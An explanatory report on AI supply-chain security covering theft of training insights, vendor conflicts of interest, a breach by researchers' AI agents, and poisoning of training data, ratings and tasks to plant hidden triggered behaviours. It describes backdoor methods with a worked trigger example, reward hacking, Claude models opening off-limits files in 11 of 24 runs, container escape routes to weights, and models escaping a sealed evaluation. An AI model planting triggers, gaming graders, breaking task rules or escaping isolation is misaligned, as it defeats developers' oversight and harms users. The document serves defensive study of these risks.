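Training methods are harder to protect than weights, mainly because they take up much less space. Output limits that protect weights do little to protect a method, because a thousand-word description of it could be sent in less than a minute under RAND's suggested limit of 400 kilobytes an hour. The method might also leak without passing through a server. Experts at RAND's workshop said that even some of the most important ideas, such as the attention mechanism on which most current language models are based, could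 leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

A thief with the weights can run the model immediately, while a thief with a training method needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to benefit from it. But the method may improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training on human feedback. Someone who had stolen the technique before it was published could have made each of their own models much more usable.

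Developers don't necessarily need to keep every insight secret. The RAND team takes no position on which ones to protect, and notes that people disagree about whether spreading general improvements is good or bad for society. Some insights lose their value within weeks because others discover them independently. A scoring guide for a model that has since been released may not be worth much protection.

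### RAND's 44 attack vectors and five levels

The 2026 report lists 44 ways to steal insights, in the same nine categories as the 2024 report. Thirty-eight come from the earlier list. The six new ones are:

- former employees who pass on what they know
- elicitation, or steering a conversation so that someone reveals a secret without realising it
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it, for instance with a hidden microphone
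- shoulder surfing, or reading someone's screen in person
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks insights

All but the last involve watching, listening to or talking to people. The report cites a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which testers who tried to read sensitive information off screens and desks succeeded 91% of the time. Contractors who work from home or in cafés are probably no better protected than office staff.

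The experts thought even amateurs could use some of the methods, including using exposed credentials, exploiting badly configured systems and attacking shared software. The cases at Mercor and Scale fit these descriptions. Mercor's attackers used a tampered library to steal credentials, and Scale's documents were open because of their sharing settings.

The expert evidence is fairly thin, though. Twenty people took part in the workshop, half of them remotely and in their own time. Only one specialised in supply-chain attacks and one in AI research, while three specialised in human intelligence (spying through people). This may have influenced the group's view that human intelligence was the most serious threat. Their views on basic precautions are more convincing because they largely agreed about the two lowest levels.

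The five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) correspond to the same classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. The main difference is compartmentalisation, which means dividing sensitive information into groups and giving each person access only to the groups they need.

| Level | Compartments | Suppliers and outside software |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | None required | Mostly the basic measures already recommended for weights |
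| ISL2 | Teams informally share sensitive work only with people who need it | A formal procedure removes departing contractors' access |
| ISL3 | Each compartment has a code word, an access list and its own confidentiality agreement | Developers review outside software and pin its versions |
| ISL4 | Each compartment has separate encryption keys | Developers keep a current list of software components and have outsiders check the hardware supply chain |
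| ISL5 | People in the most sensitive compartments work in only one of them | Different compartments use different suppliers |

The ISL3 measures might have stopped the tampered library from reaching Mercor. PyPI blocked the bad versions after about 40 minutes, so waiting a day before installing updates would have been enough. However, waiting also delays updates that fix flaws attackers are already using.

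In one example from the report, a researcher who chooses training data wants to know how the data affect a secret training method. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole method into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, the researcher gets only a summary of the effects, because their manager has to ask the other team. At ISL3, someone cleared for the secret compartment prepares the summary, and the system logs the transfer.

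Developers could treat data vendors in the same way, although the report doesn't discuss this. Its list of vendors with access to information includes cloud providers, collaboration tools such as Slack and GitHub, security tools, and contractors with access to technical systems, but not data-labelling firms. Its benchmarks are for AI developers, so a developer could meet ISL4 internally and still send a revealing scoring guide to a vendor that barely meets ISL1.

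Holding vendors to the same standard would be hard. ISL3 bans personal devices from AI research and ISL5 bans remote work on insights, but many contractors work at home on their own computers. Keeping the most sensitive insights away from vendors is probably more realistic than securing tens of thousands of homes.

### When one vendor serves several rivals

A single breach at Mercor could expose several competing developers. A developer's secrets could also reach a competitor through a shared vendor without a breach. Scale AI's customers had to consider this risk in June 2025, when Meta bought 49% of the company for about $14.3 billion and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta.

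Reuters reported that Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Google had expected to spend about $200 million with Scale that year. OpenAI also stopped working with Scale, but said it had been reducing that work for months. Scale said that it remained independent and would protect customers' data. Nothing made public shows that Meta received rivals' information, but customers had little way of checking whether it had.

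Banks and consultancies have long had this problem. David Brewer and Michael Nash proposed a formal rule for it in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989). The rule sorts files by client and groups competing clients into conflict classes. A consultant may start with any client in a class, but can't then read its competitors' files. Someone who has read one oil company's files can still read a bank's, but not another oil company's.

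Unlike Bell–LaPadula, Brewer–Nash doesn't give people fixed levels. What they may read depends on what they have already read.

A second rule covers writing. Suppose one consultant works for Oil Company A and a bank, and another works for Oil Company B and the same bank. The first could copy A's secrets into the bank's files, where the second would see them. Brewer and Nash therefore bar anyone who can read one client's confidential information from writing to another client's files. They exempt information sanitised so that it no longer identifies the client.

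For a data vendor, competing AI developers would all be in one conflict class. A vendor with four such clients would need at least four separate teams, and nobody could move between them. This would be difficult in a business built on short projects. If contractors each did three projects, with the client for each project chosen at random from the four, only about one in 16 would get the same client all three times. The vendor would have to turn the rest away from at least one project. It could soften the rule with a waiting period, as RAND suggests at ISL5 for people who change compartments.

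Separate project teams stop contractors from opening the files of projects they aren't currently on, but they don't enforce Brewer–Nash unless the vendor also checks each person's earlier projects. Hiding the client's name makes leaks less useful, but it also means contractors can't tell whether their next project is for a competitor of their last client. Many contractors also work for more than one vendor, and no vendor can check the others' records.

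The rule is even harder to apply to the people who run the vendor. Managers plan work across clients, and engineers maintain databases that may hold every client's files. If they do, an attacker who takes over an engineer's account can get around the separation between teams. When an executive leaves, as Wang did for Meta, the vendor can close their accounts but can't erase what they remember about customers' priorities. There is no evidence that Wang passed on anything confidential, but former employees are one of the six attack vectors RAND added in 2026.

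### A break-in that didn't reach the weights

An intrusion at Anthropic in October 2026 shows how separation inside a developer can limit the damage. Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages.

According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion and said it exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

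The agents entered the developer's own network rather than a vendor's, so this was in one way a harder test than the Mercor breach. Anthropic's account suggests that access to business software didn't give them access to the weights. But the agents may not have been looking for weights, and criminals or spies might have stayed in the network for months.

It is less clear whether the intrusion exposed know-how. Salary records don't explain how to train a model, but internal messages might, and Anthropic's statement that the agents didn't reach source code doesn't establish whether they saw research discussions. An AI developer can keep weights off its business systems altogether, but not everything its researchers know, because they use those systems to talk to each other.

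### What developers can do about it

A developer can split its work among several vendors so that no single breach exposes all of its material. If each vendor had a 5% chance of a serious breach each year (a made-up figure), a developer with one vendor would have a 5% chance of having all of it exposed. With five vendors, each holding a fifth of the material, the chance of at least one breach would rise to about 23%, but each breach would expose only a fifth, so the average amount exposed would stay the same.

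Splitting therefore helps most when the parts are worth much less than the whole. It helps protect a large set of tasks that a rival would need in full, but does little to protect a plan that anyone could guess from a fifth of the tasks. The vendors should also not depend on the same software. The Next Web cites an estimate that LiteLLM is present in 36% of cloud environments, so one tampered library could affect several vendors on the same day. RAND's ISL5 calls for separate suppliers for this reason. Splitting also requires the developer to manage five contracts and make sure five groups of contractors apply the same standards.

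Sending vendors less information is cheaper, at least at first. Contractors don't need to know the client's name, the release date or the model's pass rates to judge an answer, but they do need to know what counts as a good one, and withholding that could make their ratings worse. Suppose a contractor picks the better answer 80% of the time with full instructions and 70% of the time with vague ones. If three contractors with vague instructions vote independently, the majority is right about 78% of the time, so the developer would pay three people and still get slightly worse results than from one well-informed person. In practice the gap would probably be larger, because people with the same vague instructions tend to make the same mistakes.

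Developers can also mark the documents they do send. At ISL4, RAND recommends canary traps, which are slightly different versions of a document for different recipients. If a scoring guide appeared online, a developer with several vendors could tell from its wording which vendor's copy had leaked and investigate that vendor.

Hosting the work on the developer's own platform removes more of the risk. The vendor no longer has to store prompts, scoring guides or model answers, so a thief who breaks in finds mostly personnel records. OpenAI's Feather and Anthropic's feedback platforms may provide some of this protection, although neither company has disclosed how much project material its vendors still keep. But the developer has to build and secure the platform, and contractors can still photograph their screens.

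Moving the people in-house, as some developers have partly done, would be the most effective measure. Staff can work on managed computers, and having only one employer solves most of the Brewer–Nash problem. But hiring is expensive for specialists the developer needs only occasionally. At $50 an hour, the rate on OpenAI's Handshake project, two days of work a month cost about $9,600 a year, while a full-time employee would cost about $100,000. That could be worth paying for the few people who design the tasks and write the scoring guides, with outside contractors doing most of the ratings.

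## Can a vendor alter a model without access to its weights?

Training a model on a vendor's data changes the weights a little, which is why the developer buys the data. Keeping vendors away from the weight files doesn't limit this influence, as Biba's integrity model implies. A dishonest vendor could supply data that plants a behaviour the developer doesn't want, and a careless one could make the model worse.

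Researchers have planted such behaviours in small models many times. It is less certain that someone at a vendor could do it to a leading developer's largest model, where other people check the data and more training follows.

### What one example does to the weights

A very small model shows how this works. Suppose it decides whether to comply with a harmful request by computing a single score:

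s = b + c × t

The weight b applies to every request. The weight c applies only when the request contains the trigger, a certain unusual phrase, so t is 1 if the phrase is present and 0 otherwise. The model complies with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ).

Each training step moves the two weights by these amounts:

change in b = η × (y − p)

change in c = η × (y − p) × t

Here y is 1 if the example shows compliance and 0 if it shows a refusal, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size.

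Suppose that η is 0.1, c starts at 0, and ordinary training holds b at −4, so the model complies 1.8% of the time. The first planted example, which pairs the trigger with a harmful answer, raises c by about 0.098. Ordinary refusals don't contain the trigger, so t is 0 and c doesn't change, no matter how many the model trains on. When the trigger is present, the model complies half the time after about 50 planted examples and 90% of the time after about 150. Without the trigger, it still complies only 1.8% of the time, so it looks normal in tests.

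Refusals that contained the trigger would push c back down, so a planted behaviour lasts best when its trigger is rare in ordinary data. In a real model, the trigger shares weights with other text, so ordinary training disturbs the planted behaviour somewhat, but a developer can't count on that training to cancel the effect.

### How many planted examples does it take?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) reports the main experiment on this question, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, which would be hard to plant unnoticed.

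The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per weight in the main runs. The team mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds.

Whether the planted documents worked depended on their number and hardly at all on their share of the training text. A hundred weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest, and the effect was similarly strong in both.

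Those runs covered pretraining, the first and longest stage, which mostly uses public text. A second set of experiments, on the later stage of fine-tuning, is more relevant to vendors. The team trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on ordinary data mixed with planted examples of harmful answers after a trigger. Increasing the ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many planted examples were needed for the attack to work. The result was the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Souly and colleagues mention infiltrated contractors as a possible route for this kind of attack, but note that its practicality is less well studied.

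Gibberish is convenient to study because researchers can measure it without training the model further, but it isn't very dangerous. In its summary of the pretraining work, Anthropic describes the behaviours as "low-stakes". The team also didn't put the pretrained models through the safety training that a commercial model gets.

### Does the behaviour survive later training?

Two studies from 2026 tested this and got different answers.

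In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous behaviour in models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. A model working as an agent on a user's computer was supposed to download and run an attacker's program when the trigger appeared. The planted text made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens. The researchers then trained each model on clean examples, ratings and automatically scored tasks.

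The behaviour survived all three stages. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. With the other kind, even the largest model reached only 10.5%. Counting success over 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is, since 92.7% is compatible with an average success rate as low as 8% per attempt. But an agent that meets the trigger many times gives the attacker many attempts.

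In the second study, later training did remove the behaviour, at least at first. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, corrupted examples meant to teach models with up to 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests. Corrupting 90 examples, 2% of the total, made the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Training on clean ratings then reduced that rate to nearly zero.

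However, the behaviour came back when the researchers also corrupted some of the ratings. On the smallest model, bad examples alone had no lasting effect, even when they made up 4% of the refusal data. Combining 0.5% bad examples with 1% bad ratings produced compliance with every triggered request. When the training used a separate reward model, the attack worked only on the larger models and required both kinds of corruption.

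A developer that tested each stage separately could therefore conclude that both were safe when the combination wasn't. This is especially concerning if the same vendor supplies both examples and ratings, because the strongest results came from an attacker who used the same trigger twice. Two attackers with different triggers mostly had separate effects.

The amount of planted data may explain why the two studies disagree. Hu and colleagues planted about 100 million tokens, while Sanderson and colleagues corrupted a few dozen examples. The clean ratings in the second study also covered refusing harmful requests, the behaviour the bad examples had changed. Later training may work best when it covers whatever the attacker changed, but the developer doesn't know in advance what that is.

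### Corrupted ratings

A contractor who only chooses between two answers has less influence than one who writes them. In an early study of the size of this difference, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated contractors who put a trigger in their prompts and then chose the more harmful answer.

Corrupting 0.5% of the comparisons (212) cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from about 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. But the final model stayed safe until about 5% of the comparisons (roughly 2,100) were corrupted. In the second phase, the reward model scores answers that the main model has just written, and the attacker can't choose or label those.

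One contractor rating 100 pairs a day could produce 2,100 bad ratings in about a month. But on a project with 3,000 equally productive people, 5% of the ratings is the work of 150 people, so a lone contractor probably couldn't corrupt that many. A vendor employee who can edit the files before delivery could do it much more easily.

Some newer methods remove this obstacle by skipping the reward model and adjusting the main model directly from the ratings. *SAFER* (2025) cites a result in which corrupting 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to alter a model trained this way. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) studied users who could only rate answers. When 200 of 2,000 comparisons were bad, the false claims those comparisons favoured appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of free-form ones.

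However, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis showing that an attacker who can only add comparisons may need many of them. The safety of ratings therefore depends partly on how the developer uses them, which a vendor usually doesn't know.

### Corrupted tasks

A vendor that supplies training tasks might be able to alter a model even when the model learns by trial and error with automatic scoring. This kind of training might seem safer because a program judges the answers, so there are no ratings to corrupt. Sanderson and colleagues left it out of their experiments for this reason.

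In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added 200 bad tasks to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 maths, science and programming problems, without changing the scoring program. They trained five models with 3 to 14 billion weights. When the trigger was present, the share of harmful answers rose from 9–25% to 60–76%. Scores on ordinary problems were about the same as after clean training. The 200 bad tasks worked about equally well in small and large training sets.

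At usual prices, 200 tasks would cost between $40,000 and $400,000, which is well within a typical quarterly contract. But Guo and colleagues acknowledge that each task needs lengthy instructions, which makes it easier to detect than the short triggers that work with written examples. Someone who read a sample of the delivery would have a good chance of noticing these tasks.

| Study | Largest model | Corrupted data | Planted behaviour | Effect of clean training afterwards |
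|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | 13 billion weights | 250 documents | Gibberish | Safety training untested |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | 0.1% of pretraining text | Running an attacker's program | Behaviour survived |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 8 billion | 0.5% to 2% of refusal examples | Helping with harmful requests | Behaviour nearly vanished, but bad ratings restored it |
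| Rando and Tramèr | 13 billion | About 5% of comparisons | Helping with harmful requests | None; corrupted stage came last |
| Guo and colleagues | 14 billion | 200 tasks | Helping with harmful requests | None; corrupted stage came last |

Nothing in the results suggests that size protects a model. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. Souly and colleagues found that size made little difference, as did Rando and Tramèr. But Kimi K3 has about 200 times as many weights as the largest of these models, so extrapolating to it is risky. Leading developers probably also check their data more thoroughly than the researchers assumed.

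### Malice and carelessness

In all these experiments, researchers corrupted their own data. None documents a vendor or contractor corrupting data in commercial work, so they provide little evidence of how often that happens, if it happens at all.

There is more evidence of carelessness, such as the contractors who lost their places on ChatGPT projects for secretly using AI. A researcher at a newer AI company, talking to Barber and Denain about managing contractors, asked, "How do you make sure they're not just using LLMs?" Neither case shows how common this is, but both suggest that developers take the problem seriously.

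Contractors who paste in a chatbot's answers usually just want to finish sooner, but they can affect the weights more than people who make honest mistakes. When a thousand people each make their own mistakes, many of the resulting changes to the weights cancel out, but if 300 of them use the same chatbot, its mistakes and habits of style change the weights in the same direction. The developer, which paid for human work, ends up accidentally distilling another company's model.

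The problem is worse when contractors use a chatbot to rate answers, because the reward model then learns the chatbot's biases. If the chatbot gives higher ratings to long answers, the reward model will too.

Contractors can also game a scoring guide. If reviewers approve any answer that covers every point on a list, contractors will learn to cover every point whether or not the question calls for it, and the model will learn this from them. Nobody has to intend any harm. Because everyone on the project is scored by the same guide, the effect could easily be larger than one saboteur's.

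In training environments, the model itself games the grader, which is called reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of an environment's quality. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might find the real fix in a later version of the code that the vendor left in the container. The grader gives it full marks, and training makes the model more likely to look for an existing fix next time. One researcher also complained that many website copies on sale were buggy and useless because their makers had built them hastily with AI.

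Graders that check only the final result can also reward rule-breaking. Ghosh (2026), in *Signed RL Environments*, had three Claude models replace a leaked password in a simulated company. The instructions put other services' secret files off limits, but in 11 of 24 runs the model opened one anyway, and a grader that checked only the outcome would have missed it. When Ghosh repeated the rule at the relevant step, no model broke it in 24 runs. The sample is small, and Ghosh's company licenses environments of this kind, so it has an interest in showing that ordinary graders fall short. Still, the result shows how a vendor could accidentally teach a model to break rules.

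A vendor's careless mistakes are usually easier to detect than deliberate sabotage, because they affect the answers people see every day. A planted behaviour stays hidden until someone uses its trigger.

### Software from vendors

Ratings and examples can affect the weights only through training. A training environment could in principle also help someone steal the weights, because its code may run on the same cluster as the model.

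To steal the weights, malicious code in an environment would have to escape its container, find a credential that can read the checkpoints, and send the files out. Google's *High-Performance Distributed RL on GKE Standard*, a guide for cloud customers, warns about the first two steps. Ordinary containers share the host machine's operating system kernel, so a single flaw can let code escape and take over the machine. Code in a container may also be able to request the machine's login tokens from the cloud provider. The guide is about code that models write, but a vendor's code could do the same.

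Google recommends running such code in sandboxes separate from the training loop, the program that controls the training, so that an escape doesn't lead straight to the checkpoints. Stronger isolation is also practical, though it takes some engineering work. According to the gVisor project (2026), whose software puts an extra layer between a container and the operating system, the Chinese company Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. In tests, about 1.7% of cases had compatibility problems, which Tencent investigated and fixed.

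Cutting off the network blocks the last step. In Ghosh's design, the model's commands run without administrator rights on a network that has no route out, and the grader runs in a separate container with no network at all. Some tasks need a web page or a software library, so a small program supplies approved files and refuses every other request. Cutting off the network also helps against tampered libraries, like the LiteLLM versions that led to the Mercor breach, because they can't send stolen passwords to the attacker.

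The developer should also run environments under an account that can't read checkpoints, and block requests for the machine's credentials. Then code that escapes can't access anything useful, at least on that machine. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, models escaped from a sealed evaluation, which showed that such isolation can fail.

A developer could catch some problems by reading the code before running it, but there is a lot of it. More than 35 companies sell environments, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, according to SemiAnalysis. If 300 copies had 10,000 lines of code each (an illustrative figure), that would be 3 million lines. A reviewer who read 300 lines an hour would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. AI can now do much of this reading, but a careful developer would still assume that the review missed something and rely mainly on isolation.

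None of this protects against a bad grader, because it can do harm without escaping from anything. The grader determines which attempts earn points, and therefore how training changes the weights. If it rewarded the wrong behaviour in rare cases, the effect could be much like that of planted examples.

Ghosh suggests testing each grader before use to check that it gives full marks to honest solutions and zero to scripted cheats, 40 of which Ghosh published. This should catch many careless mistakes, but a dishonest vendor could choose cheats that its grader handles correctly, so the developer should write some of its own. The developer could also mark a sample of the model's attempts with a second grader and investigate any disagreements. These checks needn't cost much compared with the training. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task,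 so an extra hour of an expert's time per task, at $50, would add about 2%.

### Checking the data

Developers have several ways to check what vendors send. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, divides defences against data poisoning into those that remove suspicious data before training, those that limit its effect during training, and those that look for problems in the finished model. Little is public about which checks the leading companies use, beyond general quality reviews.

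**Provenance records** show who produced each item, when, and for which project. Sackley argues in *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance* that people have focused too much on models' outputs and too little on where their data come from. The records let a developer find and delete a dishonest contractor's work, but deleting it doesn't undo its effect on the weights. The developer generally has to retrain from a checkpoint that predates the bad data. The records also don't show whether an item is honest, and an attacker inside the vendor might be able to falsify them.

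Assigning several raters to each item limits the influence of a few dishonest ones. If 5% of raters are dishonest and the platform assigns three at random to each item, dishonest raters have a majority on about 0.7% of items. That is far below the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed to poison with a reward model, but slightly above the 0.5% that reportedly suffices in direct preference training. Using three raters instead of one also triples the cost. In the public 2022 Anthropic dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, the same person wrote each prompt and ranked the answers. Giving those jobs to different people would have made their attack harder.

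But voting relies on independent raters. Three people who ask the same chatbot will probably agree. Voting also doesn't help if someone at the vendor changes the results afterwards, so the votes should go straight to the developer.

**Hidden check questions**, whose answers the developer already knows, are good at catching careless raters. Someone who guesses between two options has a 0.1% chance of getting ten right. But a saboteur can answer them all correctly and misrate only the items that contain the trigger. The questions also stop working if contractors share them with each other.

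Limiting one vendor's share of the data may not achieve much. A vendor restricted to 1% of a set of 100,000 examples can still supply 1,000, five times the number of tasks Guo and colleagues needed. Limits probably work better for ratings. Rando and Tramèr thought the percentage of bad comparisons mattered more than the number, though they based this on only a few training runs.

The results of Sanderson and colleagues suggest a different rule: avoid buying examples and ratings for the same model from the same vendor. In one of their experiments, a clean stage of training between two corrupted ones also largely suppressed the planted behaviour. A developer could use data from its own staff for that clean stage. It could also use such data at the end of training, although the behaviour Hu and colleagues planted would have survived that.

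**Filtering** removes suspicious items before training. This is difficult for red-teaming data because they are supposed to contain harmful requests, so a filter can't discard everything harmful. Methods that clean up ratings often look for ones that don't fit the overall pattern. *SAFER* warns that these methods can miss subtle but important ratings. They could also flag an expert who correctly disagrees with everyone else as a saboteur.

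Other filters compare new data with known test questions and remove anything too similar, mainly to stop models from memorising the answers. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted triggers in test questions and had a model write new training data based on them. The triggers still worked at least 90% of the time after the rewriting and filtering.

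Mathematical guarantees against poisoning are possible but still limited. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes a way to prove that changing up to a certain number of training examples can't alter a model's output. In one setting, the guarantee held in over 90% of cases for up to nine changed examples, far fewer than most of these attacks used.

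Behavioural tests before release find problems that affect ordinary use, but they can easily miss a planted behaviour. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on standard ability tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. The poisoned models never issued the attacker's command on ordinary command-line requests without the trigger.

Training data can contain a hidden trigger and still raise a model's test scores. Wu and colleagues trained models with 3 and 4 billion weights on such data. The scores improved in all 30 versions of the experiment, and the trigger worked between 82% and 100% of the time. A developer that tested a vendor's sample and saw its model improve would therefore have good reason to buy more, even though the improvement isn't evidence that the data are safe.

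The developer can also search for triggers directly. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token phrases, and testing 1,000 a second would take nearly four months. The search would be easier if similar phrases also set off the behaviour. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that in PoisonBench, a 2024 set of tests on corrupted ratings, models often reacted to variants of the trigger that were not in their training data. But Souly and colleagues' models mostly did not react to phrases that resembled the trigger, so the developer may have to find the exact one.
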